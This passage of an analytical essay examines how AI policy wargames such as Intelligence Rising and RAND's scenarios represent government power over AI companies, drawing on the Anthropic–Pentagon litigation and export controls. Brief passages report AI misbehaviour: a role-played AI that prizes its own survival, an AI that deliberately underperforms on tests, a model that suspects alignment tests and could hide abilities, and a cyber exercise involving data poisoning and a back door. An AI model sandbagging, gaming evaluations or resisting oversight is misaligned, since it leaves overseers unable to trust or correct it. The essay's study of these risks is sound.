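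The two courts then reached opposite results within a month. On 27 August, Lin set aside the designation under section 3252 as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. She called the evidence the government had submitted to justify its actions "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under that law or the Constitution.

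Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The wording of those laws may explain part of the difference, since one applies to an "adversary" and the other to a "person", and the first term is harder to apply to an American supplier. The judges also disagreed about how far courts should defer to the military, as did outside commentators. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, took the other side in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the appeals court had widened the conduct that counts as a risk and left contractors uncertain.

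On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in late November the court had not decided whether to. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The president could penalize Anthropic for refusing to remove the two restrictions on Claude, but he could not force it to remove them. Federal agencies received the order to stop using Claude on the first day, and in September the department said it had done so. But the department never got the version it had wanted, without the restrictions. The orders also did not limit what Anthropic could train, or what it could sell to private customers with no military business.

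A facilitator in Intelligence Rising would probably turn this dispute into one opposed roll, with Anthropic complying if the roll succeeded and facing no consequences if it failed. Neither result resembles the real one, in which the punishment started immediately, one judge suspended part of it within a month, and the company kept refusing throughout. Because a round of Intelligence Rising covers two years, the facilitator can reasonably include the seven months of litigation in a single ruling. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, where a round may represent a few months, the order should take effect well before the final judgment.

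### Export controls and the risk of war

Presidents have much clearer authority over exports. Congress has given the executive broad power to restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, so a facilitator has little reason to make an American player roll dice against Congress before banning chip sales to China. Any deterrent has to come from the consequences of the ban.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The 12 players included former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Gruetzemacher, the moderator, told them the ban had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

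There is a reasonable argument for this penalty. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the long-standing idea of a "silicon shield": China avoids attacking Taiwan because war would disrupt the supply of chips. If China can no longer buy the chips, it loses less by attacking. But an invasion might well destroy the factories, which also depend on foreign machines and engineers. The net effect is uncertain, but whoever runs a game still has to choose a number.

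The probabilities a facilitator chooses can change what players learn about export controls. Suppose the chance of invasion starts at 5% each turn and the ban raises it to 10%. Over five turns, the chance of at least one invasion goes from 23% to 41%. Players would come away thinking that export controls are dangerously provocative. If the ban added only one percentage point, they might conclude that it carries almost no risk, although the legal power and the policy would be the same in both games.

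Making the ban complete is harder to defend. Real export controls leak, and the officials who impose them face pressure to relax them. The 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* discusses those limits. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. By August, after Nvidia had lobbied against the restriction, the government had agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Nobody in the Paris session seems to have had to deal with a chipmaker. The game therefore gave the American team too much control over the chips, but it may also have overstated the risk of war that came with that control.

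### The wargame for animal advocates

In September 2025, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, ran an exercise in Warsaw for 19 leaders of the animal movement. It adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise and gave players roles in governments, AI laboratories, farming companies, advocacy groups, funders and the media. The scenario began in January 2029, with China exporting an AI-run system for farming caged chickens, and the players worked through it in four rounds over three hours.

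Government orders repeatedly overrode the campaigners. In the first round, the American president banned cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells) by executive order, which froze the American industry for the rest of the game. The government also revoked or froze the tax-exempt status of some advocacy groups and foundations. Vegan employees at a leading AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming, and briefly succeeded. After the company's AI reached AGI and could replace the employees, the government ordered the company to fire them.

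Most of these orders would be harder for a real president to carry out. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it doesn't by itself outlaw a food that regulators have cleared, such as cultivated chicken, which they cleared in 2023. Florida and Alabama banned cultivated meat in 2024 through laws passed by their legislatures. A charity can challenge the loss of its tax status in court, and federal law forbids the president to ask for a tax investigation of a particular organisation. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, but they worked for the government, and presidents have no comparable power over the staff of a private AI company.

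The Anthropic dispute, which began a few months after the Warsaw game, makes the game's crackdown look less far-fetched. A president who cannot order a company to fire strikers can still threaten to blacklist it until it does. The game may therefore have accurately represented how much pressure a hostile government could put on its critics, but not the method it would use. Campaigners can challenge pressure through contracts or tax status in court, and Anthropic won its first injunction in about a month. Sentient Futures lists no judge among the game's roles. Participants came away worried that advocacy groups are "largely defenseless" against the loss of nonprofit status. This is a fair warning about the groups' finances, but it underestimates their legal defenses.

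Two other moves worked more realistically because other players determined the consequences. When the American government tightened chip export controls, China sped up its own production and signed a deal with the European Union for components. The EU blocked the Chinese chicken on regulatory grounds, and China offered a cage-free version to get into the market. This illustrates well what a large regulator without a frontier AI company can do. Sentient Futures warns that it simplified many parts of the game to keep it moving, and it doesn't present the results as predictions.

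### Too much authority and too little

The exercises overstate government power when an order requires someone else's active cooperation. A Chinese company joins the state without hesitation, an American president stops every chip, and an AI laboratory dismisses its staff on command. In each case the facilitator or the other players assume that the order is carried out. The main exception is Intelligence Rising, which includes checks on American nationalisation. These checks rely on soft power, which is a poor substitute for a court, but they are better than nothing.

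Players with government experience are more likely to make the opposite mistake. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency, who included current and former officials, thought that any shutdown of robots and other networked machines would require a partnership with the companies that build and run them, including some abroad. They also expected to depend on the owners of affected networks for information. In two of the four sessions, participants raised security and civil rights concerns about compulsory shutdown switches. The officials were probably right. But a government can also cut its normal procedures short, as the most aggressive responses in Two Moonshots required. Hegseth's department did so, unlawfully in Lin's view, and one of its two designations survived.

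Committees of careful officials can therefore understate what a determined president will do in the first few months, when a court may not yet have ruled. They may also miss how an order affects other companies. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued, in its petition for a rehearing, that the appeals court's decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If other AI companies believe this, some will accept terms they would otherwise have rejected, and the government will have gained authority without issuing another order. That effect is hard to measure, and a rehearing could reverse it.

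Facilitators could represent this without many new rules. When a president punishes a company, the punishment could take effect at once, with a dice roll each turn to determine whether a court suspends it. The players running the company and its competitors would then decide for themselves whether to give in.

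## What government players are allowed to know

Every order in these games depends on information. A president who bans chip exports, for example, needs to learn which shipments still get through.

Designers control what government players know in three ways. They write the opening briefing, and they set the secrecy rules that determine what rivals and companies can hide during play. They also decide how the government player can find out more, such as by testing a model, requiring companies to report, or spying. An exercise may provide a lot of information in one of these ways and little in another, so a cabinet can start out knowing a foreign programme very well but have no way to check what a domestic company tells it.

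### The opening briefing

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, the intelligence agencies tell the committee about a decision by China's leadership, including its $200 billion cost and 12-month deadline. Few things would be harder for real agencies to learn. The committee still has to judge whether 12 months is realistic and, in the second turn, whether an American company is right that its model is AGI. Predd and colleagues found that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Better intelligence would not have settled that disagreement, because it was partly about how to define AGI.

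Players in this exercise probably learn too much about China and too little about the company. A president can't send inspectors to a laboratory in Beijing. But a company that wants direct federal support has a strong reason to let federal testers examine its model, and the government can withhold the money until it does. Players can recommend such testing, but the exercise ends before any testers could report.

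The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) told its players much less. Its crisis simulation began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possible discovery of AGI. Each addition made another explanation possible, so the new information did not necessarily help players understand what was happening.

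*AI & Cyber* (2025) is the facilitators' briefing by ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, for an exercise at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its slides, marked "Do not distribute to the players", set out the attackers' whole plan. An attacker gets into position before play begins, opportunistic criminals strike a fictional company, and a state-sponsored attacker appears later. The steps include poisoning an AI system's training data and triggering a back door. Because the plan is written before the exercise, organisers can compare it with what the players came to believe, which they couldn't do if a facilitator invented the culprit halfway through.

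### Secret moves and spying in Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, a team can keep its policy actions or its research secret. The facilitator resolves secret moves privately and tells only that team the result. This practice goes back to the free-form games, in which the facilitator narrated the results of both public and secret actions, according to CSER. Avin and colleagues describe a cycle of negotiation, private actions, public actions and a "world update", and say that any hidden facts come out only in the debrief.

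One early game ended in 2035 with an update in which several sources had told the *New York Times* that AGI existed. Their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. A president whose own country had not built it would have known no more than a newspaper reader, which assumes that the intelligence services had found nothing beyond the press reports.

Cyber power is the main tool for finding things out. The published rules give no odds for it, but the facilitator who said Alphabet could plausibly have hidden its AGI work from a government with less cyber capability thought dice should have decided the matter. If the contest worked like the opposed roll for a takeover, with the government on four points and the company on six, the government would uncover the project 22% of the time, so it would usually miss one that took only a single turn to finish. Looking every turn for five turns,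 or ten years of game time, would raise its chance of succeeding at least once to 71%, but would use half its policy actions.

The 22% roll understates how much a state notices. Real intelligence agencies don't stop collecting when the president turns to trade policy, because thousands of staff work under standing orders. Governments also learn things they never looked for, because employees leak, rivals complain, and grid operators notice a new customer that uses as much electricity as a city. These sources would reveal a large training run more reliably than the roll does. They would reveal much less about what the resulting model can do, so the low odds may be fair for that question.

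By contrast, the game gives players too much information about their rivals' strength. In the session in which China attacked Alphabet, the Chinese player made secret moves with large resources from the first round and built up a big lead in cyber power. The American and Alphabet players still knew that China was close to winning through cyber power, so the Americans ignored Alphabet's breach of an agreement to stop most research into new capabilities. No real government can see a rival's offensive cyber strength this clearly, because much of it consists of software flaws that nobody else has found.

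The same session shows how poorly two people can stand in for a foreign ministry. China had agreed to a no-hacking pledge that would lower its cyber power by a point. The Chinese player left the pledge out of an amended draft, and the American player, short of time, signed without noticing. Real diplomats have lawyers to compare drafts. The agreement also had no arbiter and gave governments no reliable means of oversight, though the Chinese player did give up some cyber points to spy on Tencent and so win American support. Arms control treaties sometimes require states to check on their own companies for a rival's benefit, and the game's rules easily allow it.

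### Four runs of Robot Insurgency

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Smith and colleagues count 17 of them as current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. All 11 people in the fourth run had government experience, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so a difference between two groups may have several causes.

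In the first turn, the designers did not tell players who had carried out the cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world, which did little to narrow the list of suspects. Every group argued about who was responsible, because the best response to one suspect would be a serious mistake against another.

| Suspect | Response that participants favoured | China's place in it |
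|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to help secure the world's networks. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 50% chance that China is responsible, a 30% chance that a rogue AI is and a 20% chance that terrorists are. If it acts on its best guess, it has a 50% chance of being wrong, including a 30% chance of threatening the country whose help it most needs against a rogue AI.

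Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed hardening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But these steps also depend on knowing which systems are most exposed. The groups didn't know, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. Its 16 sectors, from dams to food and agriculture, cover so much of the economy that the list gives little help in deciding what to disconnect first.

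All four groups wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They thought that not knowing would push them towards aggressive, preventive action, even if that action caused disruption. A government player with poor information may therefore look more forceful than a well-informed one.

Participants wanted the government to be able to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, tell an accident from an attack, and capture copies of the model for study. Smith and colleagues proposed giving some later groups a way to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, to see how much this would help.

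### A briefer who knows the answer

RAND scripts the second turn of Robot Insurgency, so the committee learns within a week that rogue AI agents were responsible, regardless of what it did to find out. In both turns, a subject-matter expert briefs the group and answers its questions.

Few governments learn the cause of a crisis that fast, and sometimes they never do. The WannaCry attack, which locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals, began in May 2017, and the White House publicly blamed North Korea in December. American intelligence agencies may have been confident well before that. Five years after the Covid-19 pandemic began, American agencies still disagreed about whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory.

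The expert also saves players from reconciling conflicting accounts. A real committee would hear from several agencies with different theories and levels of confidence, and some agency staff would be unsure what an AI agent is. In one of the four runs, participants pointed out that a rogue AI on this scale would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need a secure channel. The intelligence reports that reach the committee could be compromised too, but players could trust everything in their briefing.

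RAND had a good reason for this choice, because the sessions are short and the scenario was about loss of control. A committee that still suspected China in the second turn might never have discussed how to fight a rogue AI, or how to work out its motives when it doesn't communicate. But Robot Insurgency doesn't show how officials behave when the week ends and they still don't know who is responsible, which is probably the more common case. RAND could measure how much the certainty matters by telling half of future groups that the agencies have only moderate confidence in the AI theory.

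Players across the series repeatedly ask for better information. In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released, and several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues report that the 119 participants in its ten exercises ranked biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build, and also wanted more proliferation monitoring and intelligence work. The design of the exercises weakens this consistency as evidence, because RAND's notetakers are listening for missing capabilities and a scenario that starts with a mystery will naturally lead players to ask for information that would solve it.

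### Relying on the developer's word

RAND Europe worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, to develop the European sessions that RAND published in July 2026. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet under attack from criminals using FlowGPT, the scenario's state-backed model. Throughout, the cabinet had no trustworthy way to measure the model's risks for itself, so it relied on assessments that the developer volunteered and might have slanted.

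Part of this dependence was probably built into the scenario, so the officials' response is stronger evidence. They listed an independent capacity to evaluate AI among their priorities, which suggests they didn't expect their own ministries to be able to evaluate it. They also found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the cabinet could not decide what to protect first. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing.

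The picture is roughly right for 2026, with some differences between countries. France had linked several public bodies into a national institute for AI evaluation in early 2025, so a French cabinet would at least have had experts to consult. Under EU law, the European Commission has the power to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and to test the model, so a German minister would have had to ask the Commission. The Commission could not start enforcing those rules until August 2026.

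The fictional government had already given up its best source of information. RAND notes that public funding and procurement would give a state leverage to obtain more information from a developer. A government that pays for a model can require access to its test results as a condition of funding. FlowGPT's sponsor apparently had not done so, and no emergency power would have secured that access in time.

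Independent testers might still not settle the matter, because a model can mislead them. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person plays the AI, so government players who want to test it have to deal with someone who can bluff. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing an AI that would put its own survival above doing right by humanity. In one story told about these exercises, the AI had good values, but nobody else at the table knew. Whenever the Western players tried to measure what it could do, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming, and they assumed the worst.

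### What governments knew in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it did not release to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The British cabinet therefore had an account of the model that did not come from Anthropic. Germany, the Netherlands and France had no such access, so RAND's premise was accurate for them.

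No British law required Anthropic to share the model, although Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". An exercise designer should therefore treat Britain's access as something the company can withdraw, perhaps when the government needs it most.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is smaller and has less money, but it also tests companies' products. teiss' *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* describes CAISI's work with OpenAI on weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The weaknesses could have let an attacker take over the computers the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. Even so, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on defence policy, described a government trying to catch up, with technical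 expertise concentrated in a handful of companies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), Executive Order 14409 has since created a classified government assessment of frontier AI while keeping to a voluntary approach.

RAND asks players to assume the world of today, which has changed since spring 2025. A group playing Robot Insurgency now would be too pessimistic if it gave the US government no ability to examine a dangerous model. But letting the president inspect any company's model on request would be too optimistic, because the government's access depends on the companies' consent.

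Access doesn't guarantee a reliable result either. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model, considered that its alignment might be under test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so good behaviour in a test is weak reassurance. The problem is smaller for tests of ability, because a model that breaks into a practice network can break into such networks, whether or not it suspected a test. However, a suspicious model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose.

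On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not publicly name the algorithms. Both companies had chosen to tell the US government first, although one had spent the year challenging its Pentagon blacklisting in court. The US briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. Companies in Intelligence Rising have little reason to make the same choice, because the state is competing with them to win, and sharing their most valuable secret would help it.

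## Speed, unity and whether orders are carried out

Knowing about a dangerous AI project helps a government only if it can act before the project ends. In an exercise, how much the government can do in that time depends on how much time each turn represents and how many moves the rules allow.

### How much a state can do in a turn

A four-hour session of Intelligence Rising covers ten to fourteen years, so each two-year round gets 35 to 50 minutes at most. A state can take two policy actions a round, or about one major move a year. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that this limit creates an "attention economy", in which players must choose among problems they would like to tackle at once.

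A government makes far more than one move a year. President Trump signed more than 200 executive orders in 2025. But one move a year is surprisingly close to the rate of major American decisions about frontier AI. The first broad controls on chip exports came in October 2022, President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, and a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. Each of these bundled many measures, and Biden's order alone gave more than 50 federal bodies more than 100 tasks. If a team writes "sign an executive order on AI safety" as one action, the facilitator could grant all of those tasks or ask the players to pick one. The facilitator's choice probably matters more than the limit of two.

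The two-action limit is harder on states than on companies. A company's main work is research, which teams assign separately from their policy actions, but a government must use its two actions for all its legislating, licensing and inspecting. An American team that passes a licensing law and answers a foreign cyberattack has used up its turn, while Alphabet can make two deals in the same turn and also train a new model.

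Governments in the game also react too slowly. Because all teams commit to their moves at once, a state can't respond to a surprise until the next round, two years later. Real governments can act much faster. Britain's institute, for example, published its tests of Mythos within a week. The delay matters most at the end of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that more than one team often reaches the most advanced AI on the final turn, when governments have no moves left.

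Slow government projects move too quickly in these games. In Contrary Research's simulation, a sample action allocates $15 billion to domestic chip factories and speeds up their permits. The game has six rounds, each representing six months. President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, in August 2022, and the government finalised its first very large award, to TSMC, in November 2024. That wait alone would take up more than four rounds.

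| Exercise | Time a round represents | Playing time | Moves per round | Moves per year of game time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 2 years | 35–50 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| Contrary Research | 6 months | 6.5 minutes | 1–3 | 2–6 |
| Robot Insurgency | 1 week between turns | about an hour | 1 recommendation | does not apply |

A president can therefore make up to six times as many moves a year in Contrary's simulation as in Intelligence Rising. Neither rate is wrong in itself, but if a player leaves Contrary's simulation thinking that governments act quickly, or leaves Intelligence Rising thinking that they act slowly, that impression comes partly from the length of a turn.

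The speed of the technology matters as much. Avin and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their game assumes fairly rapid progress in AI. They chose this pace because they could not realistically role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100, wanted a dramatic setting, and thought decision-makers should prepare in case transformative AI arrived within decades. Facilitators stress this assumption in every debrief. If the same technologies took 30 years to arrive instead of 12, an American team with the same abilities would have about 30 major moves to prepare for them, not 12. The assumption looks much less bold in late 2026 than it did in 2020, so the game's hurried governments may be more realistic than its designers expected.

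One session of the AI Futures Project's exercise began about nine months before superintelligence. Adler describes rounds of a few months each, so a government would have perhaps three rounds. In that time a president can issue orders but can hardly build anything.

RAND's committee has to reach a recommendation within a two-hour session that also includes a second crisis. The meeting is a realistic length, but players receive options that real staffs might need days to agree on. In October 1962, President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on a Tuesday and announced a naval blockade the following Monday. On the first day, many of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. A game that simulated only a single meeting on that Tuesday would have overstated how fast the government could settle on a policy, and might well have recorded an air strike as the choice.

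RAND's format also has no penalty for delay, since nothing gets worse while the committee argues. Girven lists "moments of hesitation" among the data each run provides, but a notetaker can only record that players hesitated. Contrary's simulation does penalize delay by giving teams two minutes to submit their actions, under a timer that turns red at 15 seconds. However, two minutes is unrealistically short for deciding six months of American policy.

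### A government that agrees with itself

In most exercises, one small team plays the whole government, and whatever it decides becomes the policy of every department. Teams in Intelligence Rising usually have two or three players.

The *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, which Stanford's Hoover Institution ran in 2023, explicitly assumes a united government. Players act as deputy cabinet officials during a confrontation near Taiwan. They advise the president on whether an American carrier group may switch on an AI defence system that nobody has used in a crisis and that can fire without human approval. Players are asked in their brief to cooperate because the game is "not about internal politics or inter or intra-service rivalry".

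This is sensible because Hoover ran the simulation as academic research, and groups that spent their time on a quarrel between the Navy and the Air Force would have been hard to compare with groups that didn't. The brief also sets strict material limits. The committee must plan for seven days, two destroyers in Japan can't leave port, and forces assigned to Korea are unavailable. Players may ask for reinforcements but should not assume that any will come, "certainly not within the planning horizon". So the simulation represents ships more realistically than it represents their commanders. Poor coordination between the American services contributed to the failure of the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages in Iran, a problem that a list of available forces would not have revealed.

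Agencies can disagree about many aspects of frontier AI, including who gets access to government data. Predd and colleagues report that participants in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. In a real government, each agency controls its own data under its own rules, and the official who releases a file has more to fear from a leak than from a delay. A cabinet secretary's agreement would therefore not be enough to get the data released.

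RAND's players represent the interests of their departments, although the rules don't bind them to those interests. Their recorded disagreements in Two Moonshots were mostly about which danger mattered more. Those who most feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's. Those who put more weight on threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. RAND can record that split without resolving it. This is realistic, since the committee only advises and a president would have to choose. If the same people had to submit one action, the game's record would not show the split.

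No players represent Congress or the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the White House had supported the moratorium and the president's party controlled the Senate. California passed its own frontier AI law two months later. Contrary Research warns its American team about "democratic constraints, corporate lobbying, and election cycles" and tells the Chinese team that it doesn't answer to voters. But the constraints on the American team take effect only if the AI game master applies them.

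Intelligence Rising holds an American presidential election every two rounds, or four years, and dice decide the winner. Each session includes two or three elections. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the elections significantly affect AI legislation, and decisions about how much freedom to give companies often split along party lines and can change abruptly after an election. AI decides an election only in a small number of games, near the end. The game represents well how government policy can change, and it makes long-term policies, such as an inspection regime, appropriately fragile.

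It still leaves out the midterm elections, in which the president's party usually loses House seats, even though a two-year round is the length of a Congress. An extra roll in the rounds between presidential elections could represent a president who stays in office but loses the ability to pass laws. China has no equivalent roll, so the rules themselves make Chinese policy steadier than American policy.

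The global stability score adds a second kind of pressure. It usually falls from seven to two or three by the fourth turn. At that rate it would reach zero around the sixth turn, and everyone would lose. The score developed from a measure that Avin and colleagues called "world chaos", which covered any harmful side effect of AI, including hype that distracts states from inequality or climate change.

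Because all teams share one score, it can't show unrest in one country weakening that country's government. A wave of unemployment in Ohio and a naval clash in the Pacific both lower the same number. Facilitators use a stability check when the American team attempts a takeover, but ordinary orders to agencies are carried out however unstable the world is, unless the facilitator decides otherwise. A lower score therefore makes the world more dangerous without necessarily making states less able to act. Real disorder tends to do both, except when it frightens a legislature into granting new powers, as it did with the Patriot Act.

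The Endgame is an exercise by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 players. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who attended a test in Berkeley, describes three players who acted as "The Public". After two rounds of grumbling, they launched some sort of coup against the US government, and the session ended without settling whether it had worked. Three people are too few to represent a population, and the designer suggests using leaders of labour or anti-AI groups instead. But the American players did have to consider whether anyone outside the room still accepted their authority, which a united team never has to do.

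### Who rules on an order

When a government player gives an order, somebody has to decide what happens. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators do this. The three senior facilitators ran 20, 19 and 15 games, some of them together, and the relevant experience they list is in universities and research organisations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that ruling on actions in real time can be hard because the game covers so much and players have so much freedom.

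When four teams take two policy actions each, the facilitator has to make up to eight rulings a round, in addition to handling the research results. If the facilitator has ten minutes for all eight, each ruling gets a little over a minute. That is enough time to consider whether Alphabet would obey an order, but not how an inspector would get into the building.

A facilitator who relies on judgment alone also tends to turn odds into certainties. If an order has a 60% chance of working, a careful facilitator who asks what would most likely happen will let it work, and will do the same for the next four orders like it. In reality, all five would succeed only about 8% of the time (0.6^5 ≈ 0.08). Rolling dice avoids this error by making some sensible orders fail, as some would in reality for reasons nobody at the table foresaw. But the facilitator still decides how difficult each order is, and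 dice can't correct bad odds.

Facilitators typically roll dice to decide how the story ends, even when states have agreed to slow down until AI is safe and nobody has cheated. A government can do everything right and still lose that roll, so the ending of a session is weak evidence of how capable the state was.

Contrary Research replaces the facilitator's judgment and the dice with an AI game master, which processes the actions of all five teams together, up to 15 a round. A language model can recall more statutes than most facilitators and doesn't get tired, but it may also reward an order for being well written. Under the instructions, every action has trade-offs and aggressive moves create backlash, so players can expect forceful government orders to have drawbacks whether or not real ones would. Organisers could easily submit the same set of actions 50 times and count how often an order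 succeeds, a large advantage over using a human facilitator, who can't repeat a turn that way. The count would measure the model's assumptions about governments rather than how real governments perform.

One person who had played the AI Futures Project's exercise and a much shorter one wished that both could respond accurately to creative strategies, without depending on how quickly the game master could improvise rulings. The same player thought the short game had taught about as much as the long one. Accurate rulings may matter less for teaching people about AI than for finding out what a state can do.

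The Endgame is the most extreme example of this problem. It doesn't limit how many things a team can do in a turn, and the game master's discretion is the main check. China's players, for example, can simply declare a cyberattack. The designer who attended the test found it hard to tell what the game master would allow, and proposed that actions use up resources such as talent and computing power. This would limit how much a government attempts, but it would not show whether officials carry out its orders.

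### A second turn written in advance

In RAND's exercises, the organisers write both turns of each scenario beforehand, so the players' recommendations in the first turn don't affect the second. In Robot Insurgency, rogue AI agents have taken control of factories by the second turn, whether the committee proposed isolating suspect data centres a week earlier or proposed nothing.

RAND's script presents every committee with the same events, which makes sessions easy to compare. It also means that RAND can't observe a government succeeding. Players may see things get worse despite their best efforts and conclude that nothing the United States could do would have helped, when the script never took their decisions into account.

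How much this distorts depends on what a government could have achieved in the meantime. In Robot Insurgency the distortion is probably small, since the agents were already operating around the world and a week of American action would be unlikely to stop them. It is probably also small in Two Moonshots, where participants often recommended investment and looser energy rules. Neither would have prevented an American company from announcing soon afterwards that it had reached AGI. A script would distort more in a scenario with a year between turns, because a policy would have time to work.

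RAND partly makes up for the fixed script with questions. At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks players to reconsider their first recommendations, and some groups also work backwards to what could have prevented or softened the crisis. Smith and colleagues can learn which measures officials believe would have worked, but the exercise doesn't test those beliefs. A branching script would test them a little. The organisers could write one second turn for committees that isolated the data centres and a milder one for the rest, then compare the two. This would need a second set of briefing papers, and the groups being compared would be smaller.

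### The halted training run, step by step

The order to halt a training run, described at the start, has five steps. If each is independently 80% likely to succeed, the order works 33% of the time, but an exercise that tests only the decision would show an 80% success rate. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

The same 33% can come from a very different government:

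| Step | Equal odds | One weak step |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the run and see why it matters | 80% | 95% |
| Have authority that survives in court | 80% | 40% |
| Decide before the run ends | 80% | 95% |
| Make the company comply | 80% | 95% |
| Confirm that the work has stopped | 80% | 95% |
| All five | 33% | 33% |

Here an exercise that tested only the decision would give the second government a 95% chance of success, nearly three times the real figure. One that tested only legal authority would give 40%, which is close to right. Reliable officials do little for a state whose orders don't hold up in court. Designers who can play out only one step should choose the one they think is most likely to fail.

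The steps may not be independent, either. A company that reports its training run willingly will probably also obey an order to stop it, while a company that hides the run is likely to fight the order in court and restart the work elsewhere. If the same cases tend to go well or badly at every step, the overall chance rises above 33%. It can reach at most 80%, the figure from a test of the decision alone, and a real government would reach that only if every case that failed at one step failed at all of them.

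Two independent attempts, each with a 33% chance of success, would give a 55% chance that at least one works, if there is time for both. Officials would have to notice that the first had failed, and the training run may be over by then. Intelligence Rising's two-year rounds leave room for many attempts, although a training run usually lasts weeks or months. A round of a few months in the AI Futures Project's exercise may leave room for only one attempt.

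In Intelligence Rising, one die has a 33% chance of success, almost exactly the chance of getting through all five steps. Rolling four dice, with one success needed, raises the chance to 80%. A facilitator who has a minute to rule on the order and gives the American team four dice instead of one has in effect assumed that four of the five steps are certain to succeed.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the American government could instead use the Defense Production Act to claim the computing resources that large training runs need, which would amount to a ban on frontier training outside its own project. The first and last steps would become easier, because officials would only need to know where the big data centres are, not find out about each run. The second would become harder, because experts disagree about whether the plan is feasible, especially without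 the approval of Congress or the courts. Such a government would resemble the one in the right-hand column, and a game that simply let the president invoke the Act would skip the step most likely to fail.

RAND's committee plays out the third step, and the others come up only if someone raises them. In Robot Insurgency, players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown, which brought the discussion to the fourth step. That depended on who was in the room, since a committee of people who had never tried to get a company to do anything might have recommended the shutdown without raising that doubt.

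### When the designers expect governments to lag

In most of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed, AI companies moved faster than governments could plan for or regulate, and even forward-looking policies often fell short. This result partly reflects the game's rules rather than how states behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that, unless governments act early on regulation or foresight, companies race ahead and create problems that states then have to deal with.

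The online version of the game includes a set of "concerns", harmful consequences of AI products that players can try to reduce. If companies' products produce three concerns a round and the government spends both of its actions on them, one is left over each round. After four rounds, four concerns remain and the government has done nothing else. The real rate varies from game to game, but the backlog grows whenever it is above two, even if the president spends every action on concerns.

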